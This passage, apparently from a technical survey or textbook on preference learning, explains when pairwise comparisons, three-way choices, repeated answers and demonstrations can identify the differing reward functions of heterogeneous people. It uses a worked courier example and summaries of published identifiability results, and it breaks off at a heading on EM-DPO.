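Bajari, Fox and colleagues (2009), in *The Random Coefficients Logit Model Is Identified*, use this method as part of a more general argument. The first derivative of the choice probability gives the mean of the weights, the second gives the mean of their squares, and so on. Together these averages normally determine the whole distribution. With two options, though, every even derivative of the logistic function is zero at zero. The derivatives then reveal the averages of $w$, $w^3$ and $w^5$, but not of $w^2$, which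 would show how much people differ. (The paper's title refers to choices among three or more options, where this obstacle disappears.)

Bajari and colleagues suggest a way around this for comparisons between two options, if people's weights on different features are statistically independent. The comparisons reveal the averages of $w_s w_c^2$ and $w_s$, and dividing the first by the second gives the average of $w_c^2$. This fails if the average of $w_s$ is zero. The average of a higher odd power of $w_s$ can sometimes take its place, but those averages are all zero if the weights on speed are symmetric around zero. Independence is also a strong assumption, since people who care about speed may well care less about clearance.

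The average is also identifiable in the threshold model. *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information* (2016) notes that if the options vary in every possible way, choices determine the mean of the weights but still not their full distribution.

Measuring a slope takes a lot of data, because nearly identical options produce nearly even splits. With differences of 0.1, the courier would need about 40,000 comparisons to estimate the average weight with a standard error of 0.1. Comparing neighbouring paces would give the same standard error after about 360 comparisons, but the result would not be an estimate of the average weight. The method also requires people to follow the logistic formula even when they can barely notice the difference, which is doubtful.

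### Why a fixed set of responses is harder

The slope cannot be measured with a fixed set of responses. Suppose the courier can go only at a normal or fast pace. In the earlier town, where 70% of customers have a weight of 1 and 30% have a weight of −10, 51.2% of answers favour fast although the average weight favours normal. A second town where everyone has a weight of 0.047 produces the same split of answers, but fast is better on average there. No number of comparisons between these two paces would show which town the courier is in.

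If the courier could also offer a run that is faster by only 0.1, 45% of customers in the first town would prefer it to the normal pace, compared with 50.1% in the second. The impossibility result for fixed responses therefore does not contradict the positive result for linear rewards, because small differences between responses provide information that a fixed set of responses lacks.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the error can be arbitrarily large even with only two people. Suppose one person prefers response $a$ to response $b$ with probability 0.967 and the other with probability 0.367. On average, $a$ wins two thirds of the time, just as it would if both people preferred it with probability two thirds. However, the average difference in reward is 1.41 for the first pair of people and 0.69 for the second. Moving the first person's probability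 closer to 1, and lowering the other's to keep the average at two thirds, raises the average difference without limit and leaves the data unchanged.

More responses do not solve the problem. Shirali and colleagues prove that for any set of two or more responses, a learner cannot recover the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons. One of their proofs extends the example with two people, and a simplified version goes like this:

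1. Divide the population into equal groups, one for each response. People in a group prefer its response to any other two thirds of the time, on average, and are indifferent among the rest.
2. Every comparison now splits evenly. The group that favours $a$ and the group that favours $b$ cancel out, and everyone else is indifferent between the two.
3. In one group, replace the members with equal numbers of people whose probabilities are 0.967 and 0.367. The group still prefers its response two thirds of the time, so the data do not change, but the response now has the highest average reward.

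Any of the responses could be the one with the divided group, and the data give no hint as to which.

Shirali and colleagues also use a stricter standard than identifiability. The number of comparisons must depend only on the average rewards and be enough for every population with those averages. Suppose everyone has a weight of 0.8, so that 69% prefer fast to normal. If instead 1% have a weight of 80 and the rest are indifferent, the average is still 0.8 but only 50.5% prefer fast. With 0.1% at a weight of 800, the figure is 50.05%. However many comparisons the learner has, there is some population with the same average whose answers will look like coin tosses.

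This objection also applies to the slope method. Unlimited comparisons of small differences would reveal the average weight in each of these towns, but no fixed number of comparisons would be enough for every town. A known upper limit on people's weights would help, because the learner could then choose differences so small that the logistic curve is nearly straight for everyone. With fixed responses, a limit on rewards reduces the possible error but does not remove it. The lower bound on distortion from Gölz and colleagues shows how much people can still lose.

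Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) write in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that the population's average preference is unidentifiable from choices alone, and they propose recording how long people take to answer. Their claim is right for a fixed pair of options but too broad when rewards are linear in features that vary continuously. Data for language models are closer to the fixed case, because two answers to a prompt usually differ in many ways at once and nobody has a list of features in which every user's reward is linear. A researcher could in principle connect the two answers by a long chain of tiny edits and add up the average preference at each step, but few annotators would have a meaningful preference about any single edit.

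### Why finite mixtures are usually identifiable

Other theorems seem to contradict these results. *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) considers two user types who each follow the Bradley–Terry model, with a separate reward for every option. If there are at least five options, then for almost all parameter values, anonymous comparisons determine both sets of rewards and the share of each type, so they would also determine the average reward.

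Part of the reason is that there can be more unknowns than equations. With $n$ options, each of the two types has $n - 1$ unknown rewards, because only differences matter. Adding the unknown share gives $2n - 1$ unknowns, while the comparisons provide $n(n-1)/2$ numbers, one per pair. Four options give six numbers for seven unknowns, but five give ten for nine, so a unique solution becomes possible with five options.

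Having enough equations does not guarantee a unique solution, so Zhang and colleagues turn the equations into polynomials. They prove that if such a system has at least a certain number of solutions for almost all parameter values, and exactly that number in one suitable test case, then it has exactly that number for almost all parameter values. Using computer algebra, they find that a case with five options and a 30–70 split between the types has exactly two solutions, which differ only in that the types' names are swapped. They extend the result to more options by induction.

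"Almost all" means that the parameter values for which identification fails have zero volume, like a line drawn on a sheet of paper. A model with this property is called *generically identifiable*. Someone who picked the two types' rewards at random from a continuous distribution would have zero probability of picking an exception. Exact opposites are exceptions, because the first type's rewards determine the second's. The courier's town with weights of 2 and −2 would therefore remain ambiguous even if the courier had a hundred paces.

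The impossibility theorems, by contrast, rule out a learner that succeeds for every population, so one counterexample is enough to prove them. Their counterexamples use too few alternatives, exceptional rewards or more than two types. Procaccia and colleagues point out that their own result doesn't contradict the one by Zhang and colleagues, which needs enough alternatives. Both results are correct, and which one matters in practice depends on whether real populations are far enough from the exceptions.

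A population close to an exception is almost as hard to identify as the exception itself. Suppose 70% of the courier's customers in one town have a weight of 2 and 30% have a weight of −2.1. These weights are not exact opposites, so if pace can vary continuously, unlimited comparisons would reveal both types. But in a second town, where 40% have a weight of 1.93 and 60% are indifferent, the choice probabilities differ from the first town's by less than 0.0002 for every possible difference in pace. Telling the towns apart would take tens of millions of answers. This difficulty arises on divisive questions, where people want roughly opposite things, and those are the questions on which a developer would most like to know the separate rewards.

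The theorem also assumes exactly two types. For $k$ types, the same count of equations and unknowns shows that at least $2k + 1$ options are necessary, which is seven for three types and 21 for ten. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their method could extend to more types but do not prove it. In a September 2026 survey, Fang and colleagues still call such mixtures "notoriously difficult to analyze". If people's weights vary continuously, no finite number of types describes them exactly.

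Full rankings contain more information, since each one shows how the same person orders several options. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, study types who rank options by repeatedly applying the Boltzmann formula to whatever remains. With two types and at least four options, the rankings always determine the types, even if they are exact opposites. Larger numbers of types need more options:

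| Options ranked | Not identifiable for some populations if the number of types is | Generically identifiable if the number of types is |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 or more | up to 2 |
| 8 | 5 or more | up to 6 |
| 10 | 6 or more | up to 24 |

In general, $k$ types are not identifiable from $2k - 1$ or fewer options, but they are generically identifiable from $m \ge 6$ options if $k \le \lfloor (m-2)/2 \rfloor!$. The two columns overlap because generic identifiability allows exceptions.

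Zhao and colleagues use the first part of this rule to question a published analysis of an Irish election, which sorted voters into four blocs based on their rankings of five candidates. Four types are not identifiable from fewer than eight options, and the theorem on generic identifiability applies only to six or more. A different set of blocs might therefore fit the same votes equally well.

### What an even split means

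All these results assume some model of how rewards produce choices. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) study what the answers to a single question reveal without such a model. They allow for people who have no preference, find the options impossible to compare or would rather not answer. They assume that these people pick either option with equal probability if the survey forces them to choose.

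Three numbers describe the population's view of a question. They are calculated from answers coded as 1 for the first option, −1 for the second and 0 for no preference.

- The *net preference* $\mu$ is the average answer across the population.
- The *persistent disagreement* $\tau$ is the variance between people in their own average answers, if each person could answer many times.
- The *non-binary share* $\alpha$ is the probability that a person has no preference to report.

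The first option wins a forced comparison with probability $(1 + \mu)/2$, so anonymous answers reveal $\mu$. Saravanan and colleagues prove that they reveal nothing else. Every combination of the other two numbers that satisfies

$$\alpha \le 1 - |\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2$$

fits the same data. If the answers split evenly, $\mu$ is zero, and the possibilities include three extremes. Everyone might be undecided and answer differently on another day ($\tau = 0$, $\alpha = 0$). Half the people might always choose the first option and half always the second ($\tau = 1$, $\alpha = 0$). Or nobody might have any preference at all ($\tau = 0$, $\alpha = 1$).

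For the courier's comparison of fast with normal, $\mu$ is 0.30. Persistent disagreement is 0.49 in the town with weights of 2 and −2. In the town where 60% of customers are indifferent, it is 0.14 if those customers would report having no preference. Persistent disagreement would be zero if every customer had the pooled weight of 0.63.

Each explanation calls for a different response. A developer should average out noise, offer different behaviour to people who persistently disagree, and ask a better question if people have no preference. But if two populations produce the same binary answers, any test that uses only those answers to tell them apart must be wrong at least half the time for one of them. In a simulation, a rule that used only binary answers chose among the three responses about as well as chance. The simulation used populations built to give matching answers, so the result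 illustrates the theorem but is little evidence of how often real datasets are this ambiguous.

The theorem applies to a learner that assumes nothing about how answers to different questions relate. Zhang and colleagues show that a learner can infer more from the pattern across five or more options if people follow the Bradley–Terry model and belong to two types. The theorem also assumes that people with no preference pick either answer with equal probability, which may make anonymous data look more informative than they are. If these people tended to pick the first answer on the screen, or the longer one, the data would not reveal even the net preference.

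## Which further data reveal the separate rewards

The comparisons in the last section were ambiguous because each person answered one question with two options. The courier company could instead offer a third option, ask the same customer twice, let customers decline to choose, or collect demonstrations.

Three towns from the last section make a good test, because their comparisons are identical:

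- In the *divided* town, 70% of customers have a weight of 2 on pace and 30% have −2.
- In the *lukewarm* town, 40% have a weight of 2 and 60% are indifferent.
- In the *polarised* town, 40% have a weight of 2, 30% have 5 and 30% have −5.

### Three options instead of two

Suppose each customer picks one of the three paces, following the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$. The shares now differ between towns:

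| Town | Slow | Normal | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| Lukewarm | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Polarised | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.64 |

A customer with weight $w$ picks normal with probability $1/(1 + e^{w} + e^{-w})$, which is the same for $w$ and $-w$. In comparisons, the choices of people with opposite weights cancel out, but here both groups avoid the middle option. With 200 such choices, the company would confuse the divided town with the lukewarm one only about 1% of the time.

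Bajari and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 2012 with Jeremy Fox as first author, prove a much more general result. Choices among three or more options identify the whole distribution of weights, even if each person chooses only once. Chidambaram and colleagues restate the theorem for language models, with these conditions:

1. Each person chooses from at least three options.
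2. The options' features can vary continuously in every direction around zero.
3. People's weights are independent of the options they see.
4. The averages $m_l = \mathbb{E}\,\|w\|^l$ are finite and do not grow too fast with $l$. The exact requirement, the Carleman condition, is $\sum_l m_l^{-1/l} = \infty$.

Two options hide the average squared weight, but a third reveals it. Suppose two runs have pace 0 and a third has a small pace $d$. The share of customers who pick the third run is

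$$P(d) \approx \tfrac13 + \tfrac{2}{9}\, d\; \mathbb{E}[w] + \tfrac{1}{27}\, d^2\; \mathbb{E}[w^2].$$

The term in $d^2$ gives the average squared weight, which is 4 in the divided town, 1.6 in the lukewarm one and 16.6 in the polarised one. If the Carleman condition holds, only one distribution has this average and the same averages for all other powers of the weight. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions satisfy the condition, but the log-normal distribution, which economists often use for sensitivity to price, does not.

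The second condition is the hardest to meet. Three fixed paces are enough to distinguish the three towns, but not to identify every population. Suppose 40% of customers have a weight of 2, and the rest are split equally among weights of 0, 5 and −5. They would pick slow, normal and fast with probabilities 0.27, 0.12 and 0.61, the same as in the divided town, although only 20% of them want a slow courier. A second menu with half-steps of pace would distinguish the two populations, because 24% of customers in the divided town would pick normal, compared with 19% in this one.

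A language model's answers have no short list of features that a researcher can adjust at will, so for language models the theorem is more a reason for optimism than a guarantee. The third condition can also fail, for example when people write their own prompts, because those who like long answers may well ask different questions from those who like short ones.

If there are only two user types, a fixed set of options can be enough. Zhang and colleagues prove that three-way choices generically identify two types from four options, while pairwise comparisons need five.

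Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, reach a similar conclusion under a different choice model. They assume that the values people place on the options follow a joint normal distribution, whose correlations show which tastes go together. They prove that pairwise comparisons never determine these correlations, but that rankings of three options do. For example, if every option has the same average value, all comparisons split evenly whatever the correlations. People don't have to give full rankings, because the share who rank $i$ above $j$ above $k$ equals the share who prefer $j$ to $k$ minus the share who pick $j$ from all three. The number of choices required grows roughly with the square of the number of options, because each pair has to appear together often enough.

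In the tests, a model used a person's ranking of four options to predict which of two others that person preferred. On synthetic data with strong correlations and equal averages, it was right 79% of the time after training on three-way choices and 50% after training on comparisons. On real ratings of sushi, jokes and films, training on three-way choices beat training on comparisons by up to five percentage points. However, a standard model that ignores correlations did about as well in nearly every case.

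The correlations were more useful for choosing a menu. For the best menu of two kinds of sushi, the standard model picked two cuts of tuna. The model trained on three-way choices picked tuna and sea urchin, which some people like and others dislike, and which tends to appeal to people who care less for tuna. That second menu included the favourite of more people in the test data.

### The personality experiment with three phrases

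Chidambaram and colleagues also tested whether a third option helps a program find hidden groups. They repeated the simulation with two opposite personalities, this time letting each user choose the most fitting of three phrases. The phrases came from a set of 990 that carry scores for five personality traits. As before, the program trained a language model for each group it found, using an expectation–maximisation algorithm. The table shows how often the best model for each personality predicted its choices:

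| Training data and method | Personality 1 (30%) | Its exact opposite (30%) | Personality 3 (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two phrases, one model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Two phrases, hidden groups | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Three phrases, hidden groups | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Correct group labels and plenty of data | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The third phrase helped both opposed groups, as the theory predicts, and slightly hurt the remaining one. The paper describes the three-phrase method as the best by both its measures, but a single model for everyone was more accurate for personality 3.

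For the opposed groups, the third phrase closed only 28% and 15% of the gap to the models with correct labels. Some of that gap comes from having less data. The trait scores also take only the values −1, 0 and 1, so the features do not vary continuously as the theorem requires. The cause of the gain is also a little unclear, because a choice among three phrases can carry more information than a choice between two even if it does not resolve the cancellation.

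### Asking the same person twice

Three-way choices from anonymous people do not show whether the customers who want a slow courier today will also want one tomorrow. Suppose everyone in a *moody* town has a weight of 2 on 70% of days and −2 on the rest. If each customer chooses once, the data look exactly like those from the divided town. A record of each customer's favourite pace would help only in the divided town.

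Saravanan and colleagues show that a second answer from the same person settles this. Code an answer as 1 for fast and −1 for normal, and let $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ be one person's answers on two occasions. Persistent disagreement, the variance between people in their own average answers, is then the covariance of the two:

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[Y_1 Y_2] - (\mathbb{E}[Y])^2.$$

This works because a given person's answers are independent of each other, so the expected product of two answers is the square of that person's average answer. The average answer is 0.76 for a customer with weight 2, −0.76 for one with weight −2, and 0 for an indifferent customer. In the divided town, $\mathbb{E}[Y_1Y_2]$ is therefore 0.58, and subtracting $0.305^2$ gives $\tau = 0.49$. In the lukewarm town, $\mathbb{E}[Y_1Y_2]$ is 0.23, so $\tau = 0.14$.

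The same number can be read from how often answers conflict. Two different people disagree more often than one person contradicts themselves, and the gap is exactly $\tau/2$:

| Town | Two customers disagree | One customer gives two different answers | $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | 45% | 21% | 0.49 |
| Lukewarm | 45% | 38% | 0.14 |
| Polarised | 45% | 9% | 0.72 |
| Moody, asked on different days | 45% | 45% | 0 |

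Having about 140 customers answer twice would be enough to distinguish the divided town from the lukewarm one with 99% reliability. A company could therefore collect most of its answers anonymously and repeat questions with only a small group.

The main risk is that people remember their earlier answer and repeat it. If half the customers in the lukewarm town do this, the share who contradict themselves falls from 38% to 19%, and the formula gives $\tau = 0.52$, higher than in the divided town. Leaving a few weeks between the questions should help. Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data that met their assumptions, so its accuracy with real annotators is unknown.

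### Letting people decline to choose

A "no preference" button distinguishes a weak preference from none at all, if people use it honestly. Repeated answers can't do this, because people may contradict themselves in either case. In the lukewarm town, 60% of customers would press the button. But abstentions alone don't show whether the customers who do choose would choose the same way again. Saravanan and colleagues prove that repeated answers and abstentions together determine all three of their numbers: net preference, persistent disagreement and the share of people with no preference to report.

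The button also removes the need to assume that people without a preference are equally likely to pick either option. But people might press it because they find the options incomparable, object to the question or want to finish quickly, and the method counts all of these as the same response. The three numbers describe only one question at a time, so a company can learn from them that its customers disagree about pace, but not whether the customers who want speed also want clearance.

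### Many comparisons from each person

With enough linked answers, the company could learn each customer's reward separately. Chidambaram and colleagues note that this works for linear rewards if the questions vary enough to cover every feature. Suppose a customer prefers an extra unit of speed 88% of the time and an extra unit of clearance 73% of the time. The log-odds, about 2 and 1, are the customer's weights on speed and clearance.

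The number of answers needed depends on how different the customers are. In the divided town, a majority vote over five comparisons of fast with normal puts 98.6% of customers in the right group. In the lukewarm town, 19% of indifferent customers would choose fast at least four times out of five and could be mistaken for customers who want speed.

The number of features matters more. Each person has to answer at least as many different questions as there are weights, and Chidambaram and colleagues expect realistic reward models to have far too many weights for that. Each person can answer fewer questions if we assume that people fall into a few types and combine the answers of similar people. Zhang and colleagues point out that tensor decomposition, a standard technique for separating types, needs at least three comparisons known to come from the same type, which is far fewer than it takes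 to learn one person's reward from scratch.

Even with unlimited answers from one person, the inferred reward still depends on the choice model. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* shows that if attention can vary from pair to pair, any reward that ranks each pair the way the person usually answers can fit the choice frequencies exactly, even if the person has no default leanings. Many comparisons can then reveal each person's ranking but not the strength of their preferences, which is needed to average rewards across people.

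### Using linked answers to find the average reward

Sometimes a developer needs only one policy for everyone, chosen to maximise the average reward. Shirali and colleagues ask how much information about annotators the developer needs to train that policy directly, as DPO does, without fitting a reward for each type of annotator.

Their least demanding method needs two answers from each person, which can be to different questions. Let $\Delta$ be a random person's difference in reward between two options, with average $\bar\Delta$. Standard training treats the share of people who prefer the first option as $\sigma(\bar\Delta)$. A better approximation also includes how much people differ:

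$$P \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta).$$

Pairs of answers from the same person can supply the variance that anonymous data cannot. A second model learns how likely one person is to give each pair of answers to two questions. The program then enters the same question twice, which gives the information that asking a person twice would. Nobody has to answer a question twice, so memory of an earlier answer is not a problem, but the model must extrapolate if its data do not include repeated questions.

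How well the approximation works depends on the population. Suppose half the customers are indifferent to pace and half give it a weight of 3. The actual share who prefer fast to normal is 72.6%, while the standard formula gives 81.8% and the corrected one gives 71.1%. In the divided town, the correction makes the estimate worse. The actual share is 65.2%, the standard formula gives 69.0% and the corrected one gives 55.3%. The corrected formula uses the spread of people's rewards but ignores whether the spread is lopsided, as it is when 70% want one thing and 30% want the opposite. Shirali and colleagues simulated three equally common, evenly spaced types, which suits the correction. In that simulation, the correction moved the policy away from mediocre answers and towards those with the highest average reward.

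Their most demanding setting has one person of every type answer every question, with all types equally common. Training can then recover the policy with the best average reward, using only the questions on which everyone agrees. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that all types prefer $a$ rather than all preferring $b$ are

$$\prod_u \frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)} = \exp\Big(\sum_u \Delta_u\Big),$$

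where $\Delta_u$ is type $u$'s difference in reward. The logarithm of these odds is the average difference times the number of types.

If two types have weights of 2 and −1, the average weight is 0.5. Both types prefer fast to normal 23.7% of the time and normal to fast 8.7% of the time. The log-odds of the first outcome against the second are 1, and dividing by the number of types gives the correct average of 0.5. An ordinary fit to all the answers gives 0.30.

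The two types disagree on the other 68% of the questions, so those are lost. The share lost rises quickly with the number of types. With five types at a weight of 2 and five at −2, only about one question in 40,000 would get a unanimous answer.

Shirali and colleagues prove that direct training cannot avoid this waste when there are more than three types. If a loss depends on the options only through the policy and the starting model, it can reliably find the best policy only by ignoring every split answer. This is because the chance of a particular split depends on each type's own reward, while the policy contains information only about the average. A developer can use all the answers by fitting a separate reward to each type and then averaging them, but this requires training and storing several models.

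They also tested the unanimous method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B with simulated annotators who preferred long, short or medium-length text. The learned reward agreed with the true average on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for standard training on anonymous answers. When they trained policies directly, the figures were 71.7% and 67.4%. To build the training set, they redrew the three simulated answers to each question until all three agreed. The test shows that the method corrects the bias, but it doesn't show whether the method is worth the cost, since real annotators would have to be paid for the discarded answers too.

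### Demonstrations as choices from a longer menu

A demonstration is also a choice from more than two options, so it can reveal what comparisons hide. If each customer demonstrates one run with all three paces available, the shares of slow, normal and fast are 0.27, 0.12 and 0.61 in the divided town and 0.21, 0.25 and 0.55 in the lukewarm one, the same as for three-way choices. Demonstrations can therefore separate these towns even if every contributor is anonymous. (This is an original calculation for the courier example, not a published result.)

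The learner has to know the menu of options. If the fast gear is locked, customers can only choose between slow and normal, and 35% demonstrate slow in each town, so their demonstrations don't distinguish the two towns. If the robot in the divided town has two nearly identical normal runs, customers demonstrate normal 21% of the time instead of 12%. A learner that counts those runs as one option will then find the town much more like the lukewarm one.

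The learner also has to know how closely demonstrations follow the reward. If steering is difficult and customers in the divided town demonstrate with $\beta_D = 0.5$, the shares become 0.26, 0.24 and 0.49. The share for normal is almost the same as in the lukewarm town with $\beta_D = 1$. The other two shares still differ, but a learner that doesn't know this value would have to use that difference to estimate $\beta_D$.

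Finally, the demonstrators must come from the same population as the annotators. Suppose a company collects demonstrations in the divided town and comparisons in the lukewarm one. The learner would conclude that 30% of the annotators want a slow courier, when none of them do. The comparisons would not contradict this, since they are the same in both towns. Developers of language models often hire specialists to write demonstrations and other people to compare answers, so this assumption is especially doubtful for language models.

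Longer demonstrations also help because they contain several choices by one person. If customers choose a pace separately on each of two streets, only 3% in the divided town would go fast on one and slow on the other, compared with 14% in the lukewarm town. A single demonstration then works like a set of linked answers, as long as a slip on one street does not affect the choice on the next.

In tasks with many steps, separating the demonstrators is not enough to identify their rewards. Cao and colleagues showed that a person's policy leaves one number per state undetermined in that person's reward. With three user types and ten states, thirty numbers would remain undetermined even if the learner knew every type's policy exactly.

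*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for when a second demonstrator removes this ambiguity. For each action $a$, the matrices $T_a^1$ and $T_a^2$ contain the transition probabilities in the two demonstrators' environments, and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are the demonstrators' discount factors. The test uses a matrix with one block row $[\,I - \gamma_1 T_a^1 \mid I - \gamma_2 T_a^2\,]$ for each action, where $I$ is the identity matrix. With $n$ states, the demonstrators determine the reward up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank $2n - 1$. The paper extends the test to more demonstrators and to linear rewards, which are easier to identify when they have fewer features.

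They also find that no number of demonstrators is enough to fully identify the reward if part of the state changes independently of everything else, as the weather does for a courier. A bonus for every sunny day, for example, would not affect anyone's choices. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the courier cannot influence the weather.

The test assumes that all the demonstrators share one reward. For a mixed population, it would have to hold for each user type separately, with people of that type demonstrating in two sufficiently different environments. The records would also have to link each type's demonstrations across the two environments.

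## Ensembles and mixtures of rewards

With three-way choices or several answers from each customer, the courier company may have enough data to estimate a separate reward for each type of customer. This requires fitting several reward functions at once, which researchers do for two different purposes, using overlapping names.

A *reward ensemble* consists of several models fitted to the same data, each from a different random start or resample of the answers. They all estimate the same reward, and the spread between them shows how uncertain that estimate is. A *reward mixture* consists of one reward for each user type, together with the share of people in each type. More data shrinks the spread of an ensemble but doesn't remove the differences between the rewards in a mixture, because those reflect real differences between people. Some papers, including *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye,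 2021), call a mixture an ensemble.

### What an ensemble measures

In the divided town, 70% of customers have a weight of 2 on pace and 30% have −2. If the company fits an ensemble to 100 comparisons of fast with normal, the models' weights centre near 0.63, with a standard deviation of about 0.21. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard deviation is 0.02. The models then have nearly the same weight, which no customer has. This similarity is justified because only one weight fits the data best, but it isn't evidence about whether customers agree.

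The difference matters when a program uses the ensemble to choose questions. A common measure of disagreement among the models, described in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of models that give the first of two runs the higher reward. If 13 of the first 20 answers are for fast, about 9% of models fitted to resamples would rate normal higher, so the measure is 0.08. After a few thousand answers, every model rates fast higher and the measure is zero. The program would then stop asking about pace, even though two randomly chosen customers would still disagree about it 45% of the time.

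Even for one person's reward, the evidence for choosing questions by ensemble disagreement is mixed. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) picked the pairs of clips on which their ensemble's predictions varied most. They called the rule a crude approximation and found that it worsened performance in some tasks.

Researchers still use ensemble disagreement to choose questions. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) have language models propose a short list of features, then generate imaginary runs described only by their feature totals. They ask for a comparison of the pair of runs on which the ensemble's predicted choice probabilities vary most. In simulated tasks (pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway traffic), this method usually learned rewards that ranked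 runs more accurately than rewards a language model wrote directly. It also needed far fewer answers than a neural reward model trained on randomly chosen pairs of real runs. But those two methods differed in their features and models as well as their questions, so the tests do not isolate the benefit of the ensemble. Simulated annotators and language models gave all the answers.

### Expectation–maximisation by hand

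To fit a mixture, the company has to estimate each customer's type and each type's reward, which depend on each other. If it knew the types, it could fit each type's reward separately, and if it knew the rewards, it could work out each customer's likely type. *Expectation–maximisation* starts with a guess and alternates between these two steps.

Suppose ten customers each compare fast with normal five times, with the results shown in the table below. A single reward fitted to all 50 answers has a weight of 0.66. The procedure for two types goes like this:

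1. Guess that type A has a weight of 0.5 and type B has −0.5, and that half the customers belong to each.
2. Calculate each customer's probability of belonging to type A. Under the guess, type A chooses fast 62% of the time and type B 38%. A customer who chose fast four times out of five is therefore 4.5 times as likely to be type A, which gives a probability of 0.82.
3. Refit both rewards to all the answers, counting each customer's answers in proportion to these probabilities.
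4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

| Customers | Chose fast | Probability of type A, first round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 times out of 5 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 4 times out of 5 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1 time out of 5 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 1 | Never | 0.08 | 0.00 |

In the first round, the ten probabilities add up to 6.48, so type A's share becomes 65%. Its customers account for 32.4 answers, of which 27.3 (84%) favour fast, so its new weight is 1.68. Type B accounts for the other 17.6 answers, of which 5.7 favour fast, so its new weight is −0.74. After a few more rounds, the weights settle at 2.04 and −1.86, with 70% of customers in type A. I chose the data to resemble the divided town, and the procedure roughly recovers it.

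In general, let $\eta_k$ be the share of type $k$ and $c_{ij}$ the $j$th choice of person $i$. Step 2 calculates

$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j P(c_{ij} \mid R_k)}{\sum_l \eta_l \prod_j P(c_{ij} \mid R_l)}.$$

Step 3 sets $\eta_k$ to the average of $\gamma_{ik}$ over all people and chooses the reward $R_k$ that maximises $\sum_i \gamma_{ik} \sum_j \log P(c_{ij} \mid R_k)$. The choices can be comparisons or demonstrations, because only the formula for $P$ changes. For rankings, Fang and colleagues describe a simple repeated update that Gormley and Murphy introduced in 2008 for step 3.

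Aouad and colleagues use a cruder version that assigns each person entirely to the type that best fits their answers. They then average the types' weights over people to estimate the average reward. For the ten customers this gives 0.87, closer to the divided town's true average of 0.8 than the pooled weight is. This method is risky when people give few answers. With only one answer each, it would put everyone who chose fast in one type and everyone else in the other, and estimate both types to be perfectly consistent.

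### Mixtures fitted to demonstrations

In *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) applied expectation–maximisation to inverse reinforcement learning. Their method groups demonstrations by the reward that seems to explain them, without any record of what each demonstrator wanted. This can work even with one demonstration per person, if each demonstration is long enough to contain several choices.

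Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) gives each demonstration its own reward and links the rewards through a shared prior, which avoids sorting people into types. Choi and Kim's *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (2012) keeps the types but infers how many there are using a *Dirichlet process*, a prior that always leaves some probability for a type not yet seen.

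*Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) uses the same prior with neural-network rewards. With $M$ demonstrations, each one has a prior probability of $M_k/(M - 1 + \alpha)$ of belonging to a type that already has $M_k$ of the others, and $\alpha/(M - 1 + \alpha)$ of starting a new type. The method multiplies these priors by the probability of the demonstration under each type's reward.

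Suppose the courier company has assigned nine of its ten demonstrations, six to a type with weight 2 and three to a type with weight −2. With $\alpha = 1$, the prior probability that the tenth belongs to the first type is 60%, to the second 30%, and to a new type 10%. If the tenth customer chooses the normal pace on one street, the probability that they belong to a new type that is indifferent to pace is 24%. If they choose it separately on three streets, the probability rises to 72%, because both existing types usually avoid the normal pace.

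All the rewards share one large network and differ only in a small final part, so the reward for a new type does not have to be learned from scratch. Tracking every possible assignment of demonstrations to types would take too much computation, so the program samples one type for each demonstration from the calculated probabilities and updates the rewards. In simulated grid worlds with three types, the resulting policies lost less return than policies from the methods of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues or Choi and Kim, especially when rewards were not linear in the features.

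Snoswell and colleagues fitted a mixture of rewards to GPS records of taxis in Porto, where drivers often take very different routes between the same two places. A preliminary clustering suggested about three types of driver. The mixture put 85% to 90% of drivers in types that favour roads with higher speed limits, while the remaining types favour other roads or the eastern suburbs. The results are plausible, but nobody knows the drivers' true rewards, and some of the differences may reflect passengers' requests rather than drivers' preferences.

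One demonstrator can also have several rewards. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) first uses expectation–maximisation to group students' decisions in a tutoring system, then divides each demonstration into stretches with different rewards. The second method predicted decisions better than methods that assume one reward throughout. A type here is a way of behaving at a particular time rather than a group of people, like the fast and slow days in the moody town.

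### EM-DPO: one language model per type

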